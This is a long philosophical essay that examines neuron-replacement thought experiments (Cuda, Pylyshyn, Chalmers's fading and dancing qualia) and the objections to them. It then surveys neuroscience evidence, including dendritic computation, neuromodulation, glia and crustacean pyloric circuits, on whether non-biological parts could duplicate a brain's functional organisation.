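A critic might ask Block what he would say if X-rays showed that his own head was full of trained fleas, each responsible for an entry in his machine table. Block can't decide whether he would still know that he had experience, but he thinks his argument holds either way. If he wouldn't know, his own experience would be in doubt too. If he would know, the critic has assumed that one such system has experience, which is what Block doubts. This reply defends the doubt well but doesn't strengthen it.

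Block's case is about the burden of proof. He would reject a doctrine with an absurd consequence if there were no good reason to believe either the doctrine or the consequence, and no way to explain the absurdity away. He accepts that such an explanation would undermine his argument.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think the China system seems mindless because it is too big for us to see as a single thing. A philosopher the size of a microbe, travelling through a human brain, would see widely spaced objects exchanging meaningless signals and might conclude that no intelligence could be present. They use this argument to defend functionalism about belief and desire and leave feeling to a later chapter, but it seems to apply equally well to experience.

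Size can't be the whole explanation, because Block's robot is no bigger than a person. Point of view may matter more. Block shows readers the inside of the robot's head, where the men work, but he describes the colonist from outside, growing food and breathing the air. If he had told the colonist's story from the bridge of one of the ships, the colonist's pain might have seemed as unlikely as the robot's. Block's checks on the other differences don't rule this out.

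### Cuda's stepwise replacement

The philosopher Tom Cuda (1985) tries to avoid relying on a verdict about the finished system. He argues against Searle and others who think the mind is physical but reject functionalism because it implies that things like a brain simulator made of water pipes would have experience. Cuda imagines many homunculi who know a great deal about neurophysiology, each with a tiny device that can read and change the state of a neuron. They replace the neurons of a man called Fred one at a time, until no neurons are left and the homunculi are calling out states to one another.

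Fred had experience at the start, so anyone who thinks the final system has none must explain when he lost it. Cuda considers the objection that Fred becomes an unconscious robot after one particular operation, the *m*th. That would be strange, because the *m*th operation, like the one before it, replaces only one more neuron. An objector could say instead that Fred's experience fades gradually. Chalmers centred his own, better-known version on that possibility. According to *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), his version drew on thought experiments by Cuda, Zenon Pylyshyn and Steven Savitt.

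If Cuda's argument works, experience does not require the chemistry of the synapse, which largely undermines Block's suggestion that experience depends on it. But the argument would not show that the robot with the card and buttons has experience, because replacing neurons one at a time never produces that system. Cuda says he is not trying to prove functionalism. His argument also assumes that a homunculus who reads and changes the states of neurons can do everything for Fred that a living neuron did.

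## What happens to experience if neurons are replaced one by one?

Five years before Cuda, Pylyshyn (1980) imagined replacing a brain cell by cell in *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, a short reply to Searle. Searle held that meaning something by one's words depends on the causal powers of the brain's material. In Pylyshyn's example, computer chips gradually replace the cells in your brain, and each chip gives the same outputs for the same inputs as the cell it replaces. You would probably go on talking exactly as you do now, but if Searle were right, you would eventually stop meaning anything by your words, and they would become mere noises that the circuits caused you to make.

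Pylyshyn found this astonishing and saw no argument for it. He challenged Searle to say whether the level that mattered was cells, proteins or atoms, and claimed that the "wrong" material could simulate any of them. But he was writing about meaning, not experience, and he left readers to find the consequence absurd for themselves. Chalmers later tried to say exactly what would be absurd about it.

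### Organisational invariance

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defends the principle of organisational invariance, which holds that if a system has experience, any system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has exactly the same kind of experience. Specifying an organisation means listing its components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on outside inputs. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, since a sleeping system doesn't share the experiences of its waking duplicate.

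A description of a system's organisation is "fine enough" if it determines how the system would behave in any circumstances. Chalmers thinks a description at the level of neurons is probably fine enough, and that a coarser one might be. If he is right, the critical level is no lower than neurons, and chemistry matters to experience only through its effects on the organisation.

Chalmers's principle is about what the laws of nature allow. He grants that we can conceive of a silicon duplicate without experience, but we can also conceive of a world without relativity, and that is no evidence against the theory. He does not claim that pain is identical to a functional state, which is the view that Block's example of the army challenged.

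### Fading experience

Chalmers argues for the principle by assuming that it is false and deriving something implausible. His fading qualia argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate of a person, called Robot, has no experience.
2. A series of small replacements leads from the person to Robot, and every system in the series has the same organisation.
3. Somewhere along the series, experience either vanishes suddenly or fades away.
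4. It does not vanish suddenly.
5. If it fades, some system in the middle has experience and is fully rational, but is badly wrong about what its experience is like.
6. The laws of nature don't allow a system like that.

So Robot has experience after all.

The first chip has tiny devices that turn electrical signals and ions into a digital signal, and others that turn the result back into electrical and chemical outputs. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, a digital link replaces the chemistry between them. As chips replace more neurons, chemistry remains only where chips meet the remaining neurons, and in the end it has no essential role. If glia do anything that matters, chips replace them as well.

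Like Cuda, Chalmers finds it implausible that replacing a single neuron could end experience. If it could, switching back and forth between the neuron and its chip would make the experience blink on and off. If someone replaced the neuron itself piece by piece, replacing a few molecules would end the experience. He says no known fundamental law has such a jump. Even in systems where a small cause has a large effect, the effect passes through intermediate values.

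Sebastián and Martínez (2024) tried to make sudden loss of experience more plausible, as Mogensen (2025) explains in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. In their model, the vividness of experience, *H*, changes over time at the rate *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵, where *L* corresponds to the number of active neurons. If *L* is −0.24, vividness can stay steady at about 0.77. If *L* drops to −0.26, the only steady value is zero, so losing a few neurons would end a fairly vivid experience. Mogensen objects that they give no positive reason to think experience obeys such an equation, and that *H* still falls continuously to zero. However quickly it falls, the person would have faded experience along the way without knowing it.

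The remaining possibility is that experience fades gradually. Chalmers imagines the person at a basketball game, with bright red and yellow uniforms, shouting fans and a throbbing headache. Joe, a system halfway between this person and Robot, sees faded pink instead of bright red, hears a distant rumble and feels only a mild twinge. Joe still exclaims at the vivid colours and may complain about the noise, because he has the same organisation as the original person. If that organisation also determines his judgements, Joe even judges that his experience is vivid.

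Searle denied that Joe's judgements would stay the same. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he describes a patient who wants to cry out that he is going blind but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. His beliefs about his experience are true, but they can't affect what he does. Chalmers answers that nothing in the brain could be this new, horrified thought, because the remaining neurons do what they would have done anyway and the chips do what the missing neurons would have done. I think this is a good answer to Searle's example, but it is less effective against someone who says that Joe acquires no new thoughts and that some of his old ones have stopped being genuine, as Pylyshyn's speaker stops meaning his words.

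The claim that nobody could be as wrong as Joe rests on the ordinary observation that people can generally judge their own experiences accurately unless they are distracted or irrational. Experience also fades when somebody falls asleep, but their functioning changes with it. Patients with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers says that illness has damaged how these patients form beliefs, whereas Joe reasons as well as anybody.

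Critics also compare the argument to the old puzzle about heaps, which seems to show that one grain of sand is a heap because removing a single grain never turns a heap into something else. Chalmers rejects the comparison because he allows that experience could fade gradually and gives a separate reason for thinking that the cases in the middle are impossible. He doesn't rely on each replacement being too small to end experience.

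### Dancing experience

The fading argument can't show that Robot's experience is the same as the original person's. Robot might see blue where the person sees red. The systems in between would then have experiences as vivid and varied as the person's, so none of them would be as badly mistaken as Joe.

Chalmers imagines replacing the brain with silicon a tenth at a time. If the original brain experiences red and the full silicon version experiences blue, the two experiences are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other. At least two neighbouring systems must therefore have noticeably different experiences. These two systems differ in one circuit, which is neural in one and silicon in the other. Engineers build the silicon circuit and install it as a backup in the head of the person who still has the neural version. A switch determines which circuit affects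 the rest of the brain.

When somebody flips the switch, the apple on the person's desk changes from red to blue. Flipping it repeatedly makes the colours "dance". But the rest of the brain receives the same signals either way, so the person never notices a change, even while paying full attention to the apple. Noticing is a kind of judgement, and the argument again depends on judgements staying the same. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's mistake, because the change is so sudden and striking. He adds that the argument also works if silicon has no experience at all, since the person's experience would then alternate between vivid and tepid. According to Mogensen, however, Chalmers has since come to think the fading argument is stronger.

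The backup circuit can't be too large. If it replaced half the brain, flipping the switch might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare. Chalmers also admits some loopholes:

- A shift from dark red to a slightly darker red could consist of changes too small to notice.
- Colours might change at the edge of vision, where the person is not attending.
- Circuits that run at very different speeds can't be swapped directly, although one could first speed up or slow down the whole system.
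- If experience depended on a system's distant past, a switch could not test that.

He thinks it would be arbitrary for experience to depend on chemistry only in these cases. That seems right, and the objector doesn't have any of these cases in mind.

Chalmers also points out that the molecules in an ordinary brain change constantly while their functions stay much the same. If chemistry could alter experience without anybody noticing, our own experiences might be changing all the time. An objector can partly answer this by saying that replacing one calcium ion with another keeps the same kind of chemistry, while replacing a neuron with silicon does not. But if a neuron came to produce the same signals with a different mixture of ion channels, the objector would have to say whether experience had changed, and the person's testimony would not help.

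### Can we trust Joe's judgement?

Block discussed the replacement argument in an exchange with the philosopher Michael Tye, who had endorsed Chalmers's description of the chips. Godfrey-Smith (2023) quotes parts of the exchange in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*. Block doubted that a chip could do everything a neuron does in the same time and space, but he granted the scenario for the sake of argument. He objected that the argument begs the question. Unchanged behaviour after the hardware was replaced would not show that experience stayed the same, because whether it does is what the two sides disagree about.

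This answer to Chalmers is a little too quick, because he doesn't go straight from behaviour to experience. He also relies on the premise that a rational person with experience can't be so wrong about it. But Block can then ask why that premise should hold for somebody whose brain is partly silicon. In a 2023 book, he argued that something is wrong with Joe, because the processes Joe uses to examine his own experience are misfiring completely. Chalmers had said that Joe is healthy because he functions just as the original person does. Block replied that this defines health by functional organisation, which doesn't help settle whether functional organisation is enough for experience. Mogensen agrees that the premise needs a firmer basis, but he also thinks something bizarre is going on in Joe's case and would not be surprised if somebody repaired Chalmers's argument.

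The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a similar criticism in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, drawing on work with David Billy Udell about a related test for experience in AI systems. Chalmers's argument is supposed to persuade people who doubt that Robot has experience even though it says it does. Since they already distrust what Robot says about itself, it is unclear why they should trust Joe. Somewhere in the series, a system they are asked to trust is close to one they distrust. They could extend their trust in the original person forwards along the series or their distrust of Robot backwards, and the thought experiment gives them no reason to prefer either.

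Schwitzgebel also explains why Joe's mistake would be unsurprising. Suppose, to simplify, that one part of the brain examines experience by sending queries to the other parts, such as a query to the visual area about whether a red experience is going on. A silicon visual area would send back the same signal as the original, whether or not it produced any experience, because the engineers designed it to do so. Similarly, a person with excellent eyesight would think a red tree was green if a device in front of it turned all the red light green.

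Introspection is surely messier than this, but the problem doesn't depend on the details. As Schwitzgebel (2026) writes in *AI and Consciousness*, whatever processes lead to the reports are guaranteed to produce the same reports even if experience has gone. Some philosophers think genuine introspection is never wrong. For them, the question is whether Joe is introspecting or only producing sentences that sound like introspection.

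The dancing qualia argument has the same weakness. If the backup circuit replaces the part of the brain used for introspection, the person may lack the memory or concepts needed to notice the change. Schwitzgebel compares this to missing a slight change in a shade of maroon after a blink, though he admits that a change to a different colour is much larger. He also wonders whether a person with a switch and a spare circuit still has the same organisation as an ordinary person.

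I think the most damaging reply is that everyone whose introspection has ever seemed reliable had a brain made of neurons, which produced both the experience and the report. We can assume that introspection would stay reliable in a brain that is half silicon only if we already think the material makes no difference. Even replacing a real patient's neurons would not settle this, since both sides expect the patient to report that nothing has changed.

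The functionalist is left with an appeal to simplicity. Schwitzgebel concedes that it would be more elegant to treat the person, Joe and Robot alike, but notes that readers may suspect nature is inelegant here. He accepts a conclusion close to Chalmers's for a different reason. In a universe with about a trillion observable galaxies, he thinks it would be suspiciously lucky if humans had experience and equally sophisticated species with different biology did not. This is a reason to expect that more than one material can support experience, but a much weaker reason to expect that silicon can, because evolution might always produce some feature that chips lack.

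### Is there such a thing as an exact copy?

Godfrey-Smith rejects an earlier step, the assumption that a chip could do exactly what a neuron does. He thinks the idea of a perfect functional duplicate in a different material makes no real sense. We can describe what a part does coarsely or finely, and two systems are functionally similar only to some degree. A process might take a millisecond longer in one of them, or two processes might be slightly less synchronised. Many such differences hardly matter, but they are still functional differences.

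Godfrey-Smith argues that the small differences accumulate as more neurons are replaced with chips, and that we have no reason to believe experience stays the same. It could change or fade, "First a little, then a lot." In the case of the switch, he says, an outside observer could detect differences regardless of what the person noticed.

Small delays in replacement parts could add up. Suppose each part delays a signal by 1 millisecond in a rhythm of 40 cycles a second. Each cycle lasts 25 milliseconds, so one part puts the signal 14.4 degrees behind, out of 360. If the signal passes through ten such parts and nothing corrects the delay, it ends up 144 degrees behind, which is closer to being exactly out of step with the rhythm than to being in step. But if the brain corrects the timing after each part, the signal is never more than 14.4 degrees behind. Whether small delays matter therefore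 depends on how well a brain corrects them.

Chalmers had already answered this kind of worry in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), and he raised the passage again when Godfrey-Smith gave his talk. Random noise in the brain means that the result of any operation can vary within a range. A copy only has to produce a result within that range, since the brain could have produced the same result if the noise had been different. Chalmers said that an approximation this close is as good as the real thing.

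Godfrey-Smith replied that neurons also change through use and don't respond to the same stimulus in the same way twice. The brain's activity keeps changing the rules by which it works. Comparing one operation at a time therefore misses how differences compound over time.

He is right that staying within the band is not enough. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the timing of each neuron varies randomly by about 1 millisecond either way. Over ten neurons, early and late signals partly cancel out, so the typical error is the square root of ten, or about 3.2 milliseconds, which is about 46 degrees of the 40-cycle rhythm. Ten chips that are each exactly 1 millisecond late all stay within the normal range, but because their errors are all in the same direction, they add up to 10 milliseconds, or 144 degrees.

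A better chip would fire early as often as late, and its behavior would change with use as a neuron's does, but it would be much harder to build. Divergence alone is not a problem for Chalmers, because a living brain can also take a different course without losing its experience, as in Byrnes's example of the slightly warmer room. For Godfrey-Smith's objection to work, the difference between a brain and its copy must be larger than the difference between two possible histories of the same brain, or different in kind. Whether it would be depends on everything a neuron does besides sending spikes.

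If exact copies in other materials are impossible, Chalmers's principle can still be true, but, as Chalmers more or less accepts, it implies nothing about silicon. He could still restate the fading argument for close copies. If Joe's judgements had hardly changed but his experience had become very faint, Joe would still be badly wrong about his experience. To answer this version, Godfrey-Smith would have to say that Joe's judgements change about as much as his experience does. But then the organisation has changed along with the experience, as a functionalist would expect.

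Godfrey-Smith says his argument frees us from thinking that the material can't matter, but doesn't show that it does. A physically different system might still reproduce everything important.

### A brain with no clear boundary

Mogensen grants that the chips are exact copies and looks for an alternative to both fading and sudden disappearance. He starts from a biological theory on which an experience is a certain pattern of activity spread across a brain, much as water is H₂O. When chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same but becomes less and less clearly a pattern of *brain* activity. No exact number of neurons separates a brain from something else, so in the middle of the series there is no definite answer to whether Joe has the original vivid experience. He definitely has no other experience, such as seeing faded pink.

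Mogensen compares this to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point it becomes unclear whether there is still a bronze on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anyone else.

On this account, no single replacement takes Joe from definitely having the experience to definitely not having it, and nobody who definitely has experience is wrong about what it is like. Joe may say he definitely has experience when he doesn't, but the evidence that people judge their experiences accurately comes from clear cases. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, think experience can't have borderline cases. Mogensen answers that life evolved gradually, so a sharp line between creatures with and without experience would be very hard to believe. He adds that what counts as brain activity is plainly vague, so anyone who identifies experience with brain activity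 should expect experience to be vague too.

Some philosophers think that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. If they are right, replacing one particular neuron ends Joe's experience at once. Mogensen tries to make this seem less strange by imagining a sentence about bright yellow socks that is copied repeatedly, each time in fainter handwriting. Every copy describes equally bright socks, until the writing is so faint that no sentence is left. Similarly, the brain activity that carries an experience might degrade while the experience still represented bright uniforms. Joe would find this hard to notice, because people mostly attend to what their experience represents rather than what carries it.

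The order of replacement raises another problem. Suppose the engineers begin with all the neurons that handle vision. Joe then seems to have definitely lost his sight while still hearing the crowd, and he would be wrong to say he could see. To avoid this, Mogensen has to say that the activity behind hearing produces experience only as part of a pattern that covers the whole brain. So even with his visual neurons replaced, Joe has the whole original experience, or none, or there is no definite answer.

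This follows, he argues, if a person's total experience at a moment is more basic than its parts, a view called holism. Chalmers himself accepts holism with some reservations, according to Mogensen's working paper *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2024). Some neuroscientific theories, on which local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience, count against holism. But on those theories, an experience need not reach the areas at the front that form judgements about it, so people could be wrong about their experiences without any malfunction. That would undermine Chalmers's argument in another way. In the working paper, Mogensen was confident that experience has vague boundaries but wavered on holism. He claimed to have exposed weaknesses in the argument, not to have refuted it.

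Mogensen shows that someone who already identifies experience with brain activity can describe Joe without absurdity, but his account gives others little reason to make that identification. The statue is also an awkward comparison for the objector, because whether it still counts as bronze makes no difference to its shape. A functionalist may say that whether Joe's head still contains a "brain" is likewise only a question about a word, but whether Joe has a headache doesn't seem to be just a matter of wording.

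### The price of each position

The replacement arguments do not count against the view that chemistry matters because of what it makes neurons do. A chip that left out those effects would not be a functional duplicate, so Chalmers's principle would not apply to it. The arguments target the stronger view that experience could change even if every signal, judgement and word stayed the same. Defenders of that view have to accept that a thoughtful person could be completely wrong about a headache or the colour of an apple, and that no functional test could reveal the mistake. Schwitzgebel's account of introspection makes this easier to accept, but it also means the person's reports could never be evidence for the view.

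Chalmers's position also has a weakness. Without an independent reason to trust Joe's judgements, the principle is the simplest rule that fits the human evidence, but a rule that also requires neurons fits it equally well.

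## What do neurons do that a simple replacement part would miss?

Chalmers stipulates that his chips do everything neurons do to one another. To build such a chip, an engineer would have to reproduce much more than spikes. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that neurons do so many things, and that these are so hard to separate, that very few materials, perhaps only living tissue, could do them all.

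### How a function limits its materials

Almost anything heavy can hold a door open. A contact lens, however, has to be transparent, stay in place on a moving eye, let oxygen through and cause no irritation. Those requirements and the laws of chemistry together exclude nearly every material, even though the definition of a contact lens doesn't mention any particular plastic.

Cao makes the same kind of argument about brains. Philosophers usually illustrate multiple realizability with self-contained functions that serve a single purpose. Functions in a brain overlap and depend on one another, so there are far fewer ways to realize them. In one of her examples, a green brain would be fine if it worked, because looking greyish-pink isn't a function of the brain. But plausibly no set of green materials could do everything a brain does, so the laws of nature would rule out a green duplicate anyway.

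She traces the overlap to evolution, which never separated the brain's signalling from keeping its cells alive. ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, is also a signal between them. Dopamine helps animals learn from rewards, helps control thought and affects blood flow in the cortex. Some patients with Parkinson's disease develop a gambling disorder while taking drugs to replace lost dopamine. An engineer who designed a part around one of dopamine's functions would probably get the others wrong.

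Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that creatures with different physical make-ups share some psychological states. Cao treats this as an empirical claim, and thinks it is much less likely to be true than it seemed in 1967. She asks only whether another material could have the brain's functional organisation, and says her argument is compatible with Chalmers's principle.

### Where and when a signal arrives

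The simplest artificial neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. A living neuron collects its inputs on branching fibres called dendrites, where a signal's effect depends on where it lands and what has just arrived nearby. A dendrite can even produce local spikes and release transmitter without much effect on the rest of the cell, so Cao suggests that the unit to replace may sometimes be a single dendrite. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, certain calcium channels let a dendrite compute "exclusive or", which means responding to either of two inputs but not to both together. A unit that only adds its inputs and compares the total with a threshold cannot do this. The channels make it possible by producing their largest spikes when the input is barely strong enough to trigger them and smaller spikes when it is stronger.

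Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to measure how much a simple unit leaves out. They began with a detailed simulation of a rat pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex. The simulation includes the shape of the dendrites and 12 ion channels in each stretch of dendrite. They gave it random patterns of input and trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when it would spike. Each network consists of layers of simple units that combine signals from the layer before.

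A network with a single unit was enough to imitate the simplest textbook neuron, but imitating the pyramidal cell took seven layers of 128 units each. Given one moment with a spike and one without, the larger network assigned a higher spike probability to the moment with the spike 99.1% of the time.

Beniaguev and colleagues then removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell. These receptors respond to the transmitter glutamate, but the current they pass also depends on the local voltage, and therefore on activity at neighbouring synapses. Their effects last for tens of milliseconds, so inputs that arrive at slightly different times can still combine. After the receptors were removed, a network with a single layer of 128 units between input and output predicted the cell's spikes just as accurately.

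The number of layers is less certain than the effect of removing the receptors. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the later journal version, gives a range of five to eight. Beniaguev and colleagues call their figure an upper limit because their training might have missed a smaller network. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that their networks' accuracy was already close to its maximum at four layers. Human neurons may need more layers. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, networks of every depth predicted a simulated human cell less accurately than a rat one.

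These findings count against a replacement part that only adds up its inputs, but they support a more complex one. The successful imitation contained no receptors or ions, and it ran several orders of magnitude faster than the simulation it copied. The NMDA receptors made the output depend in a complicated way on where and when inputs arrived, but a larger network of simple units could reproduce that dependence, so the difference between the two parts is one of scale.

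However, the experiment covers only part of what a neuron does. The target was a simulated neuron with fixed synaptic strengths and no surrounding glia. The networks had to match only its voltage and spikes, not anything else a living cell gives off.

### Chemicals that change how a neuron responds

Many of the brain's chemicals do something other than make a spike more or less likely at that moment. Neuromodulators, for example, can start a chain of reactions inside a neuron that changes how strongly it responds to later input. The same input may then produce one spike at one time and a burst of five at another.

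Nitric oxide is a gas that passes through cell membranes, so it can spread from the cell that made it to others nearby, whether or not a synapse connects them. Steinert and colleagues, whom Cao cites, found in 2008 and 2011 that nitric oxide regulates how excitable its target neurons are, and that its release depends on neural activity. Cao also cites work that describes nitric oxide carrying signals from blood vessels to nerve fibres.

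A wiring diagram doesn't capture a signal like nitric oxide. It shows which cells connect to which, but whether the gas reaches a cell depends on the cell's distance, the tissue in between and how quickly the gas breaks down. Like calcium, nitric oxide differs in kind from spikes because it has a concentration at each point in space, a type of property that a record of spikes lacks.

The gas's role can still be described functionally. An engineer could treat its concentration at each point as another variable, with rules for how the gas spreads and affects each neuron. If chips replaced only some of the neurons, they would need to release and detect the real gas, because the remaining neurons wouldn't respond to a substitute. If chips replaced all of them, a radio signal that weakened in the right way with distance might do the same job. Chalmers and his critics disagree about whether that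 would also preserve experience.

### Parts that change themselves

A nervous system can adjust to the loss of chemical signals. In crustaceans, a small cluster of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion drives the stomach muscles and normally receives neuromodulators from elsewhere in the nervous system. Without these chemicals, its rhythms tolerate temperature changes less well. *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness after prolonged removal* reports that if the supply stays cut off, the circuit's activity returns almost or entirely to normal within about 24 hours, with no outside help.

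Neurons regulate their own excitability. A cell that has been too quiet may put more receptors into its membrane or change its mixture of ion channels. Cao therefore counts a neuron's changes to itself as part of its output. A replacement chip might send the right spikes at first, but if it failed to change itself as the neuron would have, it would later send the wrong ones.

Plasticity, the way connections between neurons change with use, raises the same problem across many cells at once. When a synapse strengthens, the receiving cell may add receptors, and nitric oxide can carry a signal back to the sending cell. Cao considers the objection that plasticity makes no difference to what someone perceives at a given instant, and concedes that we could perhaps ignore it if we cared only about a few hundred milliseconds. But even on short timescales, such changes may help the senses adapt to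 a constant stimulus and keep the whole system stable.

A neuron changes the rule it follows, but a single fixed rule can describe those changes if the neuron's state includes enough variables. For example, if the state includes the number of each type of channel, the rule can describe how that number changes and how it affects the next spike. Growth is slightly harder to include, because Chalmers defines an organisation by listing its components, and a brain forms new synapses. But the list could include every possible synapse, with most at zero strength. In principle, then, self-modification adds an enormous number of variables but doesn't make a neuron different in kind from an ordinary component. In practice, a replacement part would have to keep all those variables up to date for years.

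### Glia

Astrocytes are star-shaped glia that wrap around synapses and may release signals of their own. Cao cites Perea and Araque, who reported in 2007 that astrocytes can increase the release of transmitter at single synapses in the hippocampus. Glia also help neurons regulate themselves by releasing TNF-alpha, a protein that adjusts the strength of synapses.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Hamilton and Attwell (2010), also on Cao's list, ask in their title whether astrocytes really release transmitters the way neurons do. Cao calls some of the findings from hippocampal slices "suggestive". Elsewhere she warns that neurons in slices often oscillate in ways rare in living animals, and that neurons grown in a dish have unusual sets of receptors.

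Ma and colleagues showed in 2016 that astrocytes in fruit flies help control how the flies startle and how they move towards or away from chemicals. In 2013 Han and colleagues put human cells that develop into glia into the forebrains of newborn mice, and the mice learned better as adults. The added cells were not neurons, so the improvement is hard to explain if glia only support neurons. But the result fits functionalism well enough, since the cells changed how the mice's synapses worked and the behaviour changed too.

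Chalmers already allowed for chips that replace glia. A full replacement would need many more chips than there are neurons, and some would have to work slowly and chemically, but glia don't seem to add a type of process that neurons lack.

### Twenty million versions of one rhythm

Work on the crustacean stomach suggests that a replacement part would not have to match a neuron in every detail. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated the circuit behind the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in turn, repeating the sequence about every 1.5 seconds. They gave each of seven synapses five or six possible strengths, and each of three model neurons five or six versions with different mixtures of ion channels. They then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

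About 20% of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, the researchers used recordings from 99 lobsters and measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, all 15 features were within the normal range for lobsters. Some pairs of circuits had nearly indistinguishable rhythms even though the strengths of the synapses and channels compared all differed by a factor of three or more.

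Most synapses could have any strength from zero to the highest value tested, but one was weak in 99.9% of the circuits that passed. It is weak in the living animal too. So the rhythm tightly constrains some details and barely constrains others, and nobody could have known which without running the simulations.

Living crustaceans vary in a similar way. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that many of the quantities that matter to this circuit differ two- to sixfold between animals. Each animal seems to produce a good enough rhythm in its own way.

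This is a real but modest form of multiple realizability. The circuits contain the same kinds of channels and synapses in different amounts, so they are poor evidence that silicon could replace any of those parts. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) came closer to a mixed system in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*. They connected living stomatogastric neurons to a simulated one, using a device that measures a living cell's voltage and injects the current the simulated partner would have caused. A computed part can therefore join a living circuit, at least if the circuit has only two cells and they exchange only electrical signals.

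### The same circuits under heat and acid

Circuits that look alike in ordinary conditions can behave very differently in others. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, isolated the three neurons that set the pace of the pyloric rhythm in 14 crabs and warmed them from 11°C to 31°C. Up to 19°C, the rhythms sped up and varied no more between animals than before. At higher temperatures, three rhythms continued to speed up until 31°C, four levelled off or slowed down, and seven stopped. The rhythms also failed in different ways, with some shrinking gradually to nothing and others switching abruptly between full strength and silence.

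Rinberg and colleagues used a simple mathematical model to explain why. When heat scaled every process in the model by the same factor, the rhythm sped up but kept its shape and never stopped. In a real neuron, heat affects the opening of ion channels more than the amount of current they can carry. With this difference included in the model, rising temperature shifted the balance between inward and outward currents, and the rhythm stopped above a critical temperature. Models that behaved almost identically at 11°C could lose their rhythm at different temperatures or not at all, so small quantitative differences between circuits could determine whether they had a rhythm when heated.

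Acidity has similar effects. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, exposed the stomach circuits of 15 crabs to solutions from pH 5.5 to pH 10.4 (the normal value is 7.8). The rhythms generally survived from pH 6.1 to 8.8, about a 500-fold range in hydrogen ion concentration. This surprised the researchers, because even moderate acid can weaken ion channel currents by up to 60%. At the extremes, some circuits kept their rhythm while others weakened or fell silent. In 10 of the 15 crabs, a strongly alkaline solution triggered a second, slower stomach rhythm that is often absent after dissection.

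Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, changed temperature and pH together in circuits from 29 crabs. At 23°C, all 15 circuits in a normal solution kept a strong, regular rhythm, but two of the eight in an acidic solution and two of the six in an alkaline solution did not. At lower temperatures, the order and relative timing of the bursts had been the same in every group, so those measurements alone would not have predicted the failures.

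Both sides can use these results. A functionalist can point out that evolution doesn't require one exact mixture of channels, and that quite different mixtures produce the same rhythm through large changes in temperature and acidity. An objector can reply that the circuits were never functional duplicates. A functional role includes responses to inputs that the system hasn't yet received, and a rise in temperature might be one of them.

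The objector's reply depends on which conditions count. Block didn't think that a flood on the Yangtze mattered to whether the people of China had the right organisation, and what happens to a crab's neurons at 31°C may matter just as little. That temperature is well outside the crab's normal range of about 3°C to 24°C. Human neurons rarely face anything comparable, since a rise of 4°C in body temperature can cause convulsions and death. A chip that kept working in a fever that would stop a neuron would differ from the neuron, but it is hard to see why that should disqualify it. The objector has a stronger case with changes in hormones, sleep and neuromodulators, which a person's brain meets every day. Prinz and colleagues note that fewer of their circuits might have passed if they had also required the right responses to neuromodulators.

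### A finer functional description

Functionalists can respond to everything on Cao's list as Lycan responded to Block's army, by writing a longer functional description. Lycan wrote in 1981 that "neuron" can be as much a functional description as "pain". A theory that mentions nitric oxide and TNF-alpha is still functionalist if it defines each by what it does. Such a theory could include every feature of the items listed so far.

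Cao agrees, but thinks this makes the functionalist's position less attractive. Each new detail excludes more materials, until the description fits only biological systems. Philosophers call a theory of mind chauvinistic if it denies minds to creatures just because they are built differently from us, and functionalism became popular partly because it promised to avoid this. Cao accepts the chauvinism and calls herself a "chauvinistic functionalist". She thinks functionalism never guaranteed that other materials would work, and that we have to find out whether they do.

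Adenosine, a chemical relative of ATP, acts on its own receptors in the brain. Neurons also have receptors for guanosine, a similar molecule, but its effects only partly overlap with adenosine's. If even a molecule this similar can't replace adenosine, a very different substance is unlikely to.

That argument is much stronger against replacing one part than against replacing everything. Guanosine fails because the receptors around it are the wrong ones. An engineer who also replaced the receptors, and whatever they act on, would no longer need anything that resembled adenosine. The new parts would have to preserve the pattern of effects, but not the chemistry that originally produced it. Cao's best reply is that the pattern includes speed, since a response that arrives too late is often not the same response, and that artificial parts might be too slow or too bulky to keep up. This is plausible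 for a part that had to calculate the behaviour of every molecule, but less so for one that leaves most of them out, as the seven-layer network did.

A very fine description also causes trouble when we compare animals, including humans, with one another. The philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that comparisons between species often mix two levels of detail. People describe pain coarsely enough that humans and octopuses both have it, but describe brains finely enough that human and octopus brains look different. The brains have a lot in common when we describe them as coarsely as the pain, and octopus pain probably isn't quite the same functional state as human pain when we describe it as finely as the brains. The problem also arises within a species. A description detailed enough to predict how each circuit responds to heat would put two healthy crabs in different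 functional states, and a similar description of people might imply that no two of them had ever felt the same pain.

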